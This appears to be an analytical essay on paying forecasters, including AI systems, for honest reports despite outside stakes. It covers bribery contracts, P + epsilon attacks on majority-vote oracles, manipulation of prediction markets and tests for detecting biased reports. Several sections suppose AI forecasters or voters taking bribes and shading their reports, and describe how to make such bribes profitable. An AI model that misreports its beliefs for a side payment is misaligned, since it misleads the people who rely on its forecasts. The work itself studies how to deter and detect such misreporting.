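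Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions. If an expert could have either of two stakes, however close together, at every possible belief, then a mechanism that asks only for the belief can guarantee honesty only by ignoring the answer. Cowgill's solution is to ask about the stake as well. In his example, a firm gains 1 from expanding a factory if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low, and a manager privately values the expansion at somewhere between 0 and 1. The firm expands if the manager's stated value and stated probability of high demand add up to at least 1, and it charges the manager 1 if it expands and demand is low. The manager then has no reason to lie. But a manager who values expansion at 0.7 and puts the chance of high demand at 40 percent still gets the expansion, on which the firm expects to lose 0.2 before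 the fee. The manager pays for influence under this contract but still has it, so the contract wouldn't give a city the decision that honest beliefs alone would support.

### The adaptive-payment mechanism

Since some distortion is unavoidable, Wüthrich and colleagues look for the payment rule that keeps it smallest. Their adaptive-payment mechanism uses the target decision as its decision rule and makes lying most expensive where a report has most influence. For a single forecaster that believes q and reports r, the expected payment changes with the report at the rate

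(β/6) · (1 + |f′(r)| / ∫|f′(x)|dx) · (q − r)

where f′ is the slope of the decision. This rate is zero only when r equals q, so honesty still earns most. Suppose spending rises steadily for reports between 30 and 50 percent and does not respond to reports outside that range. The fraction is then 5 inside the range and 0 outside, so the penalty for moving further from the truth is six times as steep inside it.

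With a plain average, every point of every report matters equally, and the mechanism reduces to a quadratic score. An early version of the paper, Wüthrich's *Eliciting Information from Participants with Competing Incentives and Dependent Beliefs*, had already described the quadratic rule as worst-case optimal.

Theorem 3 applies to decisions that are linear in the reports up to fixed limits. For these, the error under the adaptive mechanism is at most 6 · (γ/β) · ∇. Here ∇ is a second measure of sensitivity, equal to the number of influential forecasters times the most that one of them can change the decision times the steepest slope. For an average, ∇ equals ℓ²/n, and the upper limit has the same form as the lower limit in Theorem 1 apart from a logarithm, so no other mechanism can much improve how distortion scales with stakes, slope and panel size. But the constants in the two limits differ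 widely. For an average of five reports, the upper limit is about 260 times the lower one, so the theorems give little indication of how large the distortion will be.

The formulas still show that the city can raise the budget, make spending less responsive, or consult more forecasters. It can also cap each forecaster's influence, for example by treating reports below 25 percent as 25 and reports above 45 percent as 45. All of these have drawbacks. A cap, like the median, can discard an honest warning, and Wüthrich and colleagues point out that splitting a fixed budget among more forecasters gives each less reason to work hard on its forecast.

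### Pricing out a briber

Unlike a forecaster with its own stake, a rational briber has to pay the offered share on every dollar the city spends, including what the city would have spent without the bribe. If honest spending is $30 million, an offer of one cent per dollar costs $300,000 before it changes anything. Halving the offer halves both this cost and the distortion it produces. If the city's budget is large enough, the distortion is worth less to the briber than the cost at every size of offer, so the briber does best to offer nothing.

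Theorems 4 and 5 put limits on the budget this takes:

- If β/v is at most Δ / (16 × the highest possible spending), there are beliefs for which bribery occurs and distorts the decision, whatever the mechanism.
- If β/v is at least 6∇ / (the lowest possible spending), the adaptive-payment mechanism removes the motive to bribe, and spending equals f(Q).

In the paper's example, a city spends $30 million plus $1 million for each percentage point of the average forecast, and a construction company earns 5 percent of the total. With one expert, a budget of $100 million is enough to guarantee honesty, which is absurd for a project that costs at most $130 million. With 20 experts, $5 million is enough, and with 100 experts, $1 million is.

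Wüthrich and colleagues also ran a simulation to test whether such budgets are worth paying. They based it on a study in Uganda in which villagers estimated how likely their neighbours were to repay loans of about $80, and 85 percent of the 79 borrowers repaid in full. The simulated lender earned 20 percent interest on repaid loans, and a briber stood to gain 10 percent of each loan. Lending the full amount to everyone without asking anyone earned 2 cents per dollar. Asking ten recommenders and paying them enough to rule out bribery earned 1.86 cents, while asking 1,000 earned 4 cents. Asking only ten also became worthwhile when the lender made loan sizes depend less on their reports. The study in Uganda did not use the adaptive mechanism and nobody offered bribes, so the simulation is evidence about costs but not about how people behave.

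### A simpler case

The trade-off is easier to see with a plain average and a quadratic score. The following derivation, which is not in the paper, makes the same assumptions about the briber but uses a simpler payment rule.

The city spends ℓ times the average of n reports and pays each forecaster (β/n) × (1 − (r − o)²), where o is 1 if the flood comes and 0 if not. A forecaster that exaggerates by x expects to lose (β/n)x². With a stake of C per dollar, it gains C × ℓx/n. The difference is largest when

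x = Cℓ / (2β)

and spending then rises by ℓx/n, which is Cℓ²/(2βn).

A briber that offers C therefore gains v − C on the extra spending and loses C on the honest spending, A. Its net profit is

C × [(v − C) × ℓ²/(2βn) − A]

For this to be positive for some offer, vℓ²/(2βn) has to exceed A. The briber stays out if

β ≥ vℓ² / (2nA)

Splitting the same total offer among several forecasters makes no difference, because the distortions simply add up.

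If the city spends only $100,000 per percentage point with the panel whose honest forecasts were 30, 32, 35, 36 and 40 percent, ℓ is $10 million and honest spending is $3.46 million. If the firm earns 10 cents per dollar, the city needs a budget of about $289,000, which is the most it could have to pay out. Based on the forecasters' own beliefs, it would expect to pay about $224,000, or 6 percent of what it spends on the flood defences.

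With the same budget, an insurer whose own stake was worth only one cent per dollar would exaggerate by 17 points and raise spending by $346,000. Doubling the budget would halve both figures.

The budget also depends on the honest forecast. Spending is ℓ times the average forecast, so a lower average reduces the spending on which the briber must pay its share, making bribery cheaper. If the honest average were 5 percent, the city would need $2 million to protect a decision to spend $500,000. The budget grows without limit as the average approaches zero, which is why Theorem 5 requires that spending never fall to zero.

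### Paying for the report alone

The result depends on how the briber writes the contract. In the paper, the briber offers a share of all spending, which is expensive because most of that spending would have happened without a bribe. A real briber doesn't have to pay this way. If the construction firm knows a forecaster would honestly report 35 percent, it can offer a fixed sum for a report of 95 percent.

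That report costs the forecaster (β/n) × 0.6², or about $20,800, in expected score. It raises spending by $1.2 million, which is worth $120,000 to the firm. The table compares three contracts that each produce this lie when the city's budget is $289,000.

| Contract | Firm pays | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| A share of all spending | $161,600 | −$41,600 |
| A share of spending above $3 million | $57,600 | $62,400 |
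| A fixed sum for the report | $20,800 | $99,200 |

The forecaster's side would want a little more than $20,800 to accept the fixed sum, but there is plenty of room for that.

No budget is large enough to make bribery unprofitable for a firm that pays only for distortion. The firm's profit from an exaggeration of x is vℓx/n − (β/n)x², which is positive for any small enough x. Its best choice is x = vℓ/(2β), the same exaggeration the forecaster would choose if it owned the firm's stake. Bribery through a contract on the report is therefore equivalent to the case in Theorem 1, where the city can reduce the distortion but not eliminate it. To limit the exaggeration to five points, the city would need a budget of $10 million, as much as it would spend on flood defences if a flood were certain.

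Enlarging the panel also stops helping. If the firm can bribe every forecaster, it buys the same exaggeration from each, and the total distortion, vℓ²/(2β), does not depend on the number of forecasters.

Even if the city published only its total spending, so the firm never saw individual reports, the firm could still offer the forecaster a share of spending above some baseline, since subtracting a constant from the payment does not change the forecaster's incentives. With a baseline of $3 million, the city would need a budget of about $2.2 million to keep the firm out, instead of $289,000.

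The paper's example has the same weakness, because the city has announced that it will spend at least $30 million regardless of the forecasts. A company can give the experts the same reason to exaggerate at a much lower cost by offering them a share of only the spending above $30 million. The $5 million budget for 20 experts is too small to counter that offer whenever the honest average forecast is below 15 percent.

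### Whether a copy would reveal the honest report

To pay only for distortion, the firm needs some idea of what the honest report would have been. With a human expert it could only guess, but if an AI forecaster runs on a publicly available model, the firm could ask a copy the same question.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies this possibility in general terms, through games in which one player can pay to run a copy of another and learn what it will do.

 

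*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops the assumption that the copy predicts perfectly, because an AI may use random numbers that the simulator cannot foresee. Language models usually choose their answers partly at random. This is a small obstacle to forecasting, since the firm can run the copy a hundred times and average the results.

More seriously, the model may not have a settled belief to reveal. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether language models act as if they hold coherent beliefs. If the answer changes with the wording of the question, the firm learns little from a copy of the model unless it also knows the city's exact question. An operator who takes the bribe can avoid this problem by running the actual forecaster before changing its report.

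The firm may not need a copy. With the $289,000 budget, a forecaster loses at most about $52,200 by reporting 95 percent instead of a lower honest estimate, even if that estimate is zero, so a flat offer slightly above that amount is enough for any of them. The firm makes a profit as long as the honest report would have been below about 69 percent, and it could use public flood records to judge whether that is likely. Running a copy mainly saves money, by showing that $20,800 would have been enough.

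### When the outcome comes late or never

A scoring rule can't be applied until the outcome is known. In the flood example, the city has to wait up to five years to pay, while the firm can pay at once. An owner who discounts future money at 10 percent a year values a dollar in five years at 62 cents. Even against a share of all spending, the city's budget then has to rise from $289,000 to about $465,000.

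The decision can also change the outcome. If the city asks whether the town centre will flood and then builds a barrier because of the answer, an accurate warning may look like a false alarm. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines forecasts that influence what they predict and, for yes-or-no questions, develops scoring rules that limit dishonesty as tightly as desired. The city could more simply ask about rainfall or the river's level upstream, neither of which the barrier affects. Other decisions leave no outcome to observe. If a company cancels a new car because of a poor sales forecast, nobody learns how well it would have sold.

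Partial evidence can sometimes replace the full outcome. *Elicitability* (2025) considers an analyst who could manipulate a study undetected, such as a drug company assessing its own product for a regulator. A set of trusted data may be too small to repeat the study but large enough to base payments on. Without any independent evidence, the remaining option is peer prediction, which pays participants by comparing their reports with one another. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no peer-prediction model that deals with stakes from outside the mechanism.

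### Whether the money matters to anyone

All of these calculations assume that somebody on the participant's side wants the city's payment. Telling a model about money does not seem to be enough to make it want the money. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and decoding letters. Promising money for each correct answer in the prompt had no detectable effect on performance. No model received anything, and a model that already solves every addition problem cannot improve, so the result is weaker evidence about honesty than about effort. If it does carry over to honesty, neither the city's scoring rule nor an outsider's bribe would influence a model just by being described in its prompt.

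The payments matter more to the owner, who can spend them, but owners may not respond as the theory assumes. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* explains that a rule that makes honesty the best choice for someone who cares only about the average payment may not do so for someone who dislikes uncertain payments. For example, if an owner's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment and the owner believes the risk is 20 percent, the owner does best under the quadratic score to report about 26 percent, even without a bribe. This is unlikely to matter for a large AI company, to which a $57,800 fee is a minor sum, but it could matter for a small operator.

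People also misunderstand scoring rules. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people reported their beliefs less truthfully when they were told about the incentives in a leading scoring rule. When people chose directly among the payments on offer, most did not pick the one the theory predicts.

An owner has more to lose than the score. In the fixed-payment example, the firm had $99,200 to spare after covering the forecaster's lost score. A 10 percent chance of losing contracts worth $1 million, an expected loss of $100,000, would use up all of it. Such a penalty can deter small lies in a way that a scoring rule cannot, because an owner who is caught loses the contracts whether the exaggeration was five points or sixty. Its strength depends on the chance of getting caught, which may well be lower for a smaller lie.

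### Bribers who do not fit the model

Theorem 5 protects the city only from a briber who wants to make money and whose gain rises steadily with spending. A political opponent who wants the project to fail, or a foreign government that wants the city to waste its funds, may accept a loss. The city's payments still make each lie more expensive, so a briber with limited funds can buy less distortion, but no budget for those payments is large enough to stop the bribes.

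A profit-seeking firm's gain can also jump at a threshold. Suppose the construction firm earns nothing extra until spending reaches $4 million, when the project adds a floodgate worth $500,000 to the firm. Spending would be $3.46 million if the forecasters were honest, so one of them has to exaggerate by 27 points to reach the threshold. Even if the firm pays a share of all spending, as the paper assumes, the exaggeration costs it only about $62,400. The budget of $289,000 was enough to deter a firm earning 10 cents per dollar, but this firm would profit by more than $437,000.

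The theorem also assumes that the briber pays what it promised. If a promise never comes due, the briber pays nothing, however large the city's budget is.

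## Bribes that may never have to be paid

A briber can promise to pay only if the attempt fails, and so pay nothing if it succeeds. Such conditional bribes are most dangerous to panels whose members are paid for agreeing with one another, which is one way to pay participants when nobody will ever learn the right answer.

Suppose an old levee has cracked, and the city asks five AI systems whether it is still safe. If most of them vote "unsafe", the city will demolish it and pay the construction firm to build a new one, so nobody will find out whether the old levee would have held. The city therefore can't use a scoring rule, but it could pay each system $10 if its vote matches the majority. The city would hope that each system votes honestly because it expects the others to. In game theory, a Schelling point is an answer that people can settle on in this way without talking to one another.

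The main working examples are blockchain oracles. A blockchain is a shared public ledger, and some blockchains run smart contracts, which are programs that move money automatically when a condition is met. A smart contract has no direct access to facts such as who won an election or whether a levee failed, so it depends on an oracle, a service that supplies them. Some oracles ask holders of a digital token to vote, then reward voters in the majority or fine those in the minority.

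### The P + epsilon attack

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a way to corrupt such a vote for free, and credits Andrew Miller with the idea. P is the reward for siding with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount. Suppose the levee is in fact safe. Before anyone offers a bribe, a participant faces these payments:

| | Most others vote "safe" | Most others vote "unsafe" |
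|---|---|---|
| It votes "safe" | $10 | $0 |
| It votes "unsafe" | $0 | $10 |

Each participant does best to vote as it expects the others to vote. The construction firm now promises $11 to anyone who votes "unsafe", payable only if "safe" wins:

| | Most others vote "safe" | Most others vote "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| It votes "safe" | $10 | $0 |
| It votes "unsafe" | $11 | $10 |

Voting "unsafe" now pays more whether the firm succeeds or fails. A participant that votes "unsafe" earns $11 instead of $10 if the firm fails, and $10 instead of nothing if it succeeds. If all five follow this reasoning, "unsafe" wins unanimously and the firm owes nothing. Raising the reward to $1,000 does not help much, because the firm can promise $1,001 and still pay none of it.

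### When one vote decides

The tables leave out the case where the other four participants split evenly. The fifth participant's vote then decides the result, so that participant is in the majority and earns $10 either way. If it would lose anything from a wrong decision, it should vote "safe".

DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, described a version with 99 players, each of whom also loses 1 if the attack succeeds. A commenter pointed out that a split of 50 honest votes and 49 bribed ones would then be stable, because no player could gain by switching. The briber would fail and owe 49 × 11 = 539. Buterin replied that confusion and mistakes would upset such a fine balance in any large group, and that he prefers to assume no single voter ever decides the result.

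That assumption fits thousands of token holders better than a panel of five. If each of the other four participants is equally likely to vote either way, they split evenly 37.5 percent of the time. A participant then does best to vote "safe" if a wrong decision would cost it more than about $9.20. On a panel of 99, the loss would have to exceed about $63. A small panel with some stake in getting the answer right therefore has a protection that a large crowd lacks, but the firm can weaken it by promising more. If the firm promises $100 per vote, voting "safe" is the better choice on the five-member panel only for a participant that would lose more than $83 from a wrong decision.

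### Whether the firm can make the promise

The participants have to believe that the firm would pay. It could rely on its reputation, leave the money with a trusted third party, or put it in a smart contract, which pays out automatically so that briber and voter do not have to trust each other. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) built and evaluated three such contracts aimed at validators, the operators whose votes keep the Ethereum blockchain running. One buys votes for the briber's version of the ledger. Another pays validators to leave, which increases the briber's share of the remaining votes. The third auctions influence over the random numbers that Ethereum uses.

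A contract for the levee vote would need to take the result and each participant's vote as inputs. If the city announced only its decision, the contract would lack the data to determine whom to pay, and the firm would have to rely on the participants' own reports of how they voted.

The firm also needs enough money to cover a narrow failure. If "safe" wins, at most two of the five participants voted against it, so the firm risks only $22. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with the remedy of requiring a large deposit from each participant and taking more of it from the minority when the vote is closer. If a participant could lose a $1,000 deposit as well as the $10 reward, the firm would have to promise more than $1,010 per vote. The attack would still cost nothing if it worked, but fewer bribers could make the promise credible. But an honest dissenter would lose the deposit too, so a participant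 that alone had spotted a flaw in the levee would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Buterin considers another scheme, in which voters in each round decide who deserved the previous round's reward. A briber would then have to corrupt every later round too. Buterin finds the scheme fragile, because if voters expect someone to buy a single future round outright, they have a reason to side with the briber in every earlier round.

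Williams and Peterson (2019), in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, argue that the underlying mistake is to reward agreement with the majority whether or not the majority is right. In their alternative, people who ask the oracle questions pay a fee to everyone holding tokens in a reporting pool. Before asking the next question, the asker removes the tokens of anyone who lied last time, even if the liars were the majority. Those tokens stop earning fees and lose value, so lying is unprofitable if this loss is larger than everything the liars could gain, including from side bets. But the design works only for facts that anyone can quickly check online, so it would not work for questions about the condition of a levee.

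### Voters who refuse

If three of the five participants would vote "safe" whatever the offer, the attack fails and the firm has to pay anyone who took its side. Bitcoin's miners face the same kind of payoffs. When the reward for backing the winning version of the ledger was 25 bitcoins, an attacker could have promised 25.01 to each miner who backed a fraudulent version that then lost. Bitcoin survived anyway, and Buterin suggests that this may be because enough miners were honest to make attackers doubt that they would succeed.

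Token holders have a further reason to refuse a bribe. Hart Lambur, a founder of the oracle UMA, told DL News that UMA's voters want their tokens to gain value, and that a manipulated system would make the tokens worthless. This is a good reason for large holders to refuse, but a small holder's vote hardly affects the result, so a small holder can take the bribe and rely on others to protect the token's price.

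### Rival offers

Someone who would lose from a false result can make a counter-offer. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that this makes the attack much riskier than it looks. Suppose a taxpayers' group answers the firm by promising $20 to anyone who votes "safe", payable only if "unsafe" wins.

| | Most others vote "safe" | Most others vote "unsafe" |
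|---|---|---|
| It votes "safe" | $10 | $20 |
| It votes "unsafe" | $11 | $10 |

Participants now earn most by voting for the side that loses. The winning side pays nothing, while the losing side may owe money to almost half the panel. Each side therefore has a reason to keep raising its offer, and neither can withdraw for free if its promise is binding.

The post suggests that participants would back the higher of two bribes, H and L, with probability H/(H + L), which is 65 percent here. That can't be right for a large panel, because "safe" would then win almost every time and any participant would do better by switching to "unsafe" and collecting $11. The two votes pay equally well when "safe" wins about nine times in ten. With 99 participants voting independently, "safe" wins that often when each votes for it about 56 percent of the time. The firm would usually lose the vote and owe around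 42 participants a total of about $460.

A reply to the post reports a similar case outside cryptocurrency. In the takeover battle between Mesa Petroleum and Unocal, one side made the shareholders an offer of this kind and the other answered with its own. The reply also describes a defence that needs no rival briber. If participants can appeal a decision and the winners share a fixed pot, some of them may force an appeal in the hope that the attacker runs out of money and has to pay.

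Bidding wars are weak protection for the city. The side that can lock up the most money has the advantage, even if it is wrong, although the author expects some participants to vote honestly regardless, which helps the side that is right. There may also be no rival bidder. For simplicity, the post assumes that one party stands to lose as much as the attacker gains, but thousands of taxpayers would share the cost of an unnecessary levee, and none would find it worthwhile to fund a counter-offer. Buterin makes the same point about an attack that harms many people at once.

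### Peer prediction with outside incentives

More elaborate forms of peer prediction can withstand some outside incentives. In *Infochain*, Goel, van Schreven and colleagues (2019) consider customers who report whether a web service was good or bad. Anyone who reports "bad" receives a refund of c times the share of customers who reported "bad", so without any other payment everyone would report "bad".

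Their method compares each customer's answer with that of a randomly chosen peer. If the answers match, the customer receives α × (1/R − 1), where R is how often other people give that answer across all questions. If they differ, the customer loses α. A match on a rare answer therefore pays much more than a match on a common one. Goel and colleagues prove that honesty is each customer's best choice, provided that the others are honest, when

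α > c × (1 + (n − 1)γ) / (nβ)

Here n is the number of customers, and γ is the highest probability that any customer who had good service would assign to a peer having had bad service. β measures how strongly one customer's experience predicts another's.

In the paper's example, the service is good 95 percent of the time, and a customer who had good service puts the chance that another customer did too at 96 percent. With ten customers and a refund of $100, falsely reporting "bad" brings an expected refund of $13.60. To outweigh this, α has to be at least $65. Even so, honest customers earn on average only about 1.2 percent of the refund, because most of the gains and losses cancel out. With 25 customers, the figure falls to 0.7 percent.

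The weakness is that it is also stable for everyone to report "bad". Goel and colleagues report that any fraction of honest participants above zero is enough to rule this out, but the rewards may have to be much larger. The following figures use the same reward formula, though the calculations are not in the paper. If half of the other customers are always honest and the rest always complain, α has to rise from $65 to about $2,800 to make honesty the best choice, and honest customers then earn about $30 each on average. If almost nobody else is honest, α has to be about $9,500 and the average payment is about $95, nearly as much as the refund.

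Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*, reach a similar conclusion about networks whose members measure one another's location or internet speed. Under their payment rule, truthful reporting is the only stable outcome if there is any chance that one observer is unconditionally honest. The network's owner could meet this condition by running an observer itself. But they show that, in general, no mechanism for these networks can resist participants who collude.

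One honest participant would not protect the levee panel, because a simple majority reward does not pay more for a rare answer. If the other four accept the firm's offer, "unsafe" wins four to one. The firm can also raise its promise after it sees what the city pays, whereas the web service's refund is public and fixed. Goel and colleagues' method therefore helps most when the principal knows how large the outside incentive can be.

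There is little evidence that such schemes work on people. Goel and colleagues' tests used simulated participants and measured the computing cost of running their system on Ethereum. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game. The workers gave fewer truthful reports than people who were simply asked, because the rewards encouraged them to coordinate on untrue answers. Nobody in the experiment had an outside reason to lie, so it shows that rewarding agreement can make reports less truthful even without a briber.

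### The UMA vote on Ukraine's minerals

Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, sends disputed results to UMA. Anyone can propose a result by putting up a $750 bond, and anyone can challenge it. UMA's token holders then vote. Votes from those with more tokens count more, and voters in the minority pay a penalty.

*Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025), a CoinDesk report, describes a market with $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April 2025. The market's estimated probability of "yes" jumped from 9 to 100 percent between 24 and 25 March, and the bets were settled as "yes" although there was no official agreement. Polymarket accepted that the settlement was premature but refused refunds, saying that it was not a market failure.

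Suspicion fell on a wallet called BornTooLate.Eth, which had voted "yes". According to *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025), its owner had spent more than a year building up about 1.3 million UMA tokens, which made the wallet one of the five largest voters. The tokens would have cost over $2 million, while the biggest winner on the bet made only about $55,000. UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack. The high cost of the tokens doesn't rule one out, because the owner kept them and could sell them or use them in other votes.

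The owner of a large block of votes cast them for a false result. Neither report describes anyone paying or promising money to a voter, so on the public record this was not bribery. If the owner had also bet on "yes", the vote was a case of a competing incentive, but neither report establishes that the owner had placed such a bet.

There is better evidence that UMA voters often have bets on the questions they decide. In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the result in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets usually held more than half the votes. Barron's (2026) found a higher rate, with voters who had active bets taking part in 36 of 50 randomly sampled votes from a four-month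 period. These voters always voted the way they had bet.

That perfect match is weaker evidence of manipulation than it seems, because an honest person who thinks the answer is "yes" would also bet on "yes" and vote for it. One voter, known as Scout, told The Wall Street Journal that he routinely did both. He argued that people with money at stake research disputes more carefully than those without. UMA's parent foundation said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

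Some bettors also try to influence the voters. In chat logs seen by DL News, a token holder said that prominent bettors frequently asked for votes that matched their bets. Such a request would become a bribe if the bettor offered something in return.

UMA fines voters who end up in the minority. Polymarket described this to Barron's as a fine for incorrect votes, which gives voters a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. But if voters expect a few large holders to back a false result, the fine gives them a reason to vote for it too. A P + epsilon attack would exploit the same rule, though none of these reports describes anyone offering such a bribe to UMA's voters.

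Polymarket has since begun to reduce its dependence on UMA. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reported in October that Polymarket's new system can take results from UMA, from a rival oracle called Chainlink or from other sources.

### If the voters are AI models

The following argument is inferred from the payoffs rather than from experiments on AI voters. Suppose the city's five participants are copies of one model with the same instructions and evidence, so they nearly always vote alike. No copy can then expect to collect $11 by voting "unsafe" while the others vote "safe". The copies are in effect choosing between five votes for "safe" and five for "unsafe", and each copy receives $10 either way. DanielVarga noted that this reasoning works best for players who know they are software copies of one another. If the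 copies reason this way, a slight preference for the truth is enough to defeat the bribe.

The copies could do slightly better if each voted "unsafe" at random about one time in ten, because they would sometimes collect the firm's $11 while "safe" still won. Each copy would gain only about six cents on average, and the firm would get the result it wants less than 1 percent of the time.

The same similarity could also make the attack more reliable. A model might see from the payoff table that "unsafe" pays more in both columns and vote for it, and all five copies would then do the same. A human panel is more likely to include someone who refuses or never hears of the offer. Offering a conditional bribe to identical copies costs the firm almost nothing, because it loses money only if they split. If they all accept, the firm wins and owes nothing, and if they all refuse, nobody has earned the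 $11.

Whether the bribe works depends largely on who receives the money. If one company owns all five participants, it earns the most, $52 instead of $50, by having three vote "safe" and two vote "unsafe", and the city still gets the right answer. If five companies each own one, every owner faces the original payoff table and can overrule its model's vote. The city can then rely on the argument about copies only if the owners don't interfere with their models.

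Copies also weaken the majority reward even without a briber. Peer prediction assumes that participants agree because they have observed the same thing. Five copies may agree that the levee is safe because they share a blind spot, and the city would pay each of them $10 for agreeing.

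## Whether a bribe can stay hidden

A bribe is worth little to the construction firm if the city finds out in time, because the city can then set the report aside before it decides. There is a reasonable argument that most bribes would come to light:

- To change a decision, a distortion has to be large, repeated over many decisions or spread over many participants.
- A large distortion stands out from the other reports.
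- A repeated distortion builds up a record that someone can test.
- A distortion spread over many participants involves more people, and any of them may talk.
- Every bribe also needs an offer and a payment, which leave traces.

A bribed forecast is harder to spot when the lie is small. Suppose five forecasters' honest estimates are 30, 32, 35, 36 and 40 percent, and each point in the mean releases $1 million. If the middle forecaster reported 95 percent, it would be 55 points above the next highest, and anyone reading the list would ask about it. But if it adds only five points, it reports 40 percent, the same as the highest honest forecast. The mean still rises by one point, which releases another $1 million. A small, one-off lie by one participant can therefore be worth buying when a lot of money depends on each point, or when the honest result falls just short of a threshold.

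### Five points in 817 markets

Prediction markets are a good place to test whether a small distortion will last or whether other people will see that the number is wrong and correct it. Traders in these markets buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. A trader who thinks the price is wrong can make money by trading to correct it.

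*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) summarises older, reassuring evidence that traders in laboratory markets expected manipulation and allowed for it, and that known attempts to manipulate real markets moved prices only briefly.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a site where about 10,000 active users bet a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They placed bets that raised the price by 5 percentage points in the first group and lowered it by 5 points in the second, and they left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

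| Time since the bet | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the effect reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Excluding markets that had settled by day 60, the last gap was 5.9 points, so 41 percent of the effect had reversed. Other traders pushed prices back, but most of the reversal came in the first week, and more than half of the effect remained.

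The effect of manipulation faded faster in some markets than in others. Where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, 47 percent of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. The figure was 51 percent for markets with more trading in the previous day and 19 percent for those with less, and 33 percent for markets with more traders and 17 percent for those with fewer. Only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The effect remained clear even among the markets with the most traders.

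Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the small size of their bets may have helped. A shift of 5 points left a plausible price, whereas a huge jump might have persuaded nobody. This is a conjecture, because they did not vary the size in that experiment. A draft of their paper was already circulating when they repeated the experiment on 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, so they cut the shift to 4 points in case a string of identical 5-point moves aroused suspicion. The gap between prices in the raised and lowered markets again lasted for all six days of complete data.

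The experiment measured how long the effect lasted, not whether anyone could detect it. But the paper's standard errors imply that a typical price drifted by about 5 points in a week for unrelated reasons, while less than 4 points of each bet's effect remained. Nobody looking at one market could have distinguished the bet's effect from the unrelated drift. The researchers could because they knew which markets they had bet in and averaged over hundreds of them.

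Price moves of this size are also common. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, counted 44,976 moves of at least 5 points during concentrated, one-sided trading in 2024 and 2025, or about 60 a day. They do not treat these moves as evidence of manipulation, because a large trade may reflect new information. An investigator who opened a case for each one would mostly investigate honest traders.

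The Manifold markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than $2 to move. Prominent markets are far more expensive to move. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that moving a Polymarket price by 5 points and getting the news to cite it takes roughly $0.7 million to $1 million of trading.

### A rich trader with a fixed opinion

A simulation makes manipulation look harder. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, modelled an election market with 100 well-informed bettors and one rich bettor who always valued the contract at 10 cents more than its expected true value. This bettor needed about 40 percent of all the money in the market, or 67 times as much as the average rival, to cause a meaningful error. When the price settles, the error is

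price error = ρ × (W − η)

where ρ is the rich bettor's share of the money, W is that bettor's valuation and η is the true value. With 40 percent of the money and a valuation 10 cents too high, the price ends up 4 cents too high. A plain average of five forecasts follows the same rule, with ρ equal to one fifth.

Distortions faded more slowly when the other bettors were slow to update their beliefs. Copying the market price had little effect on the recovery unless the copying was strong, in which case the price could swing back and forth.

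The simulated bettor needed a fortune, but $2 was enough on Manifold. A likely reason is that the simulated bettors received new, independent evidence at every step, while many Manifold traders probably took the price as evidence. This would explain why a second estimate on Metaculus seemed to help. In Rasooly and Rozzi's own model, traders who rely entirely on the price never undo a manipulation.

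The flood panel has less protection than either kind of market. Well-informed bettors in the simulation earned more when the rich bettor was present, so they had a reason to correct the price. A forecaster paid for its own accuracy earns nothing by correcting someone else's report. A distorted report therefore makes up a fifth of the average until somebody removes it.

### How many forecasts it takes to find a bias

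Suppose a forecaster exaggerates by b points on every question. The city wants a test that wrongly flags an honest forecaster 5 percent of the time and catches a dishonest one 80 percent of the time. The number of questions it needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / b²

where σ is the typical random variation in one comparison. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection.

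The city could compare each forecast with what happened. Each outcome counts as either 0 or 100 percent, so σ is about 50 points if the events are close to even odds. Finding a 5-point bias then takes about 7.84 × 2,500 / 25 = 784 resolved questions.

Comparing each forecast with one from an honest copy of the same system detects bias much faster. If each report has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two reports has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. Detecting the same bias then takes 7.84 × 18 / 25 = 5.6 comparisons, so six are enough.

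| Exaggeration on every question | Resolved outcomes needed | Comparisons with an honest copy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19,600 | 142 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 36 |
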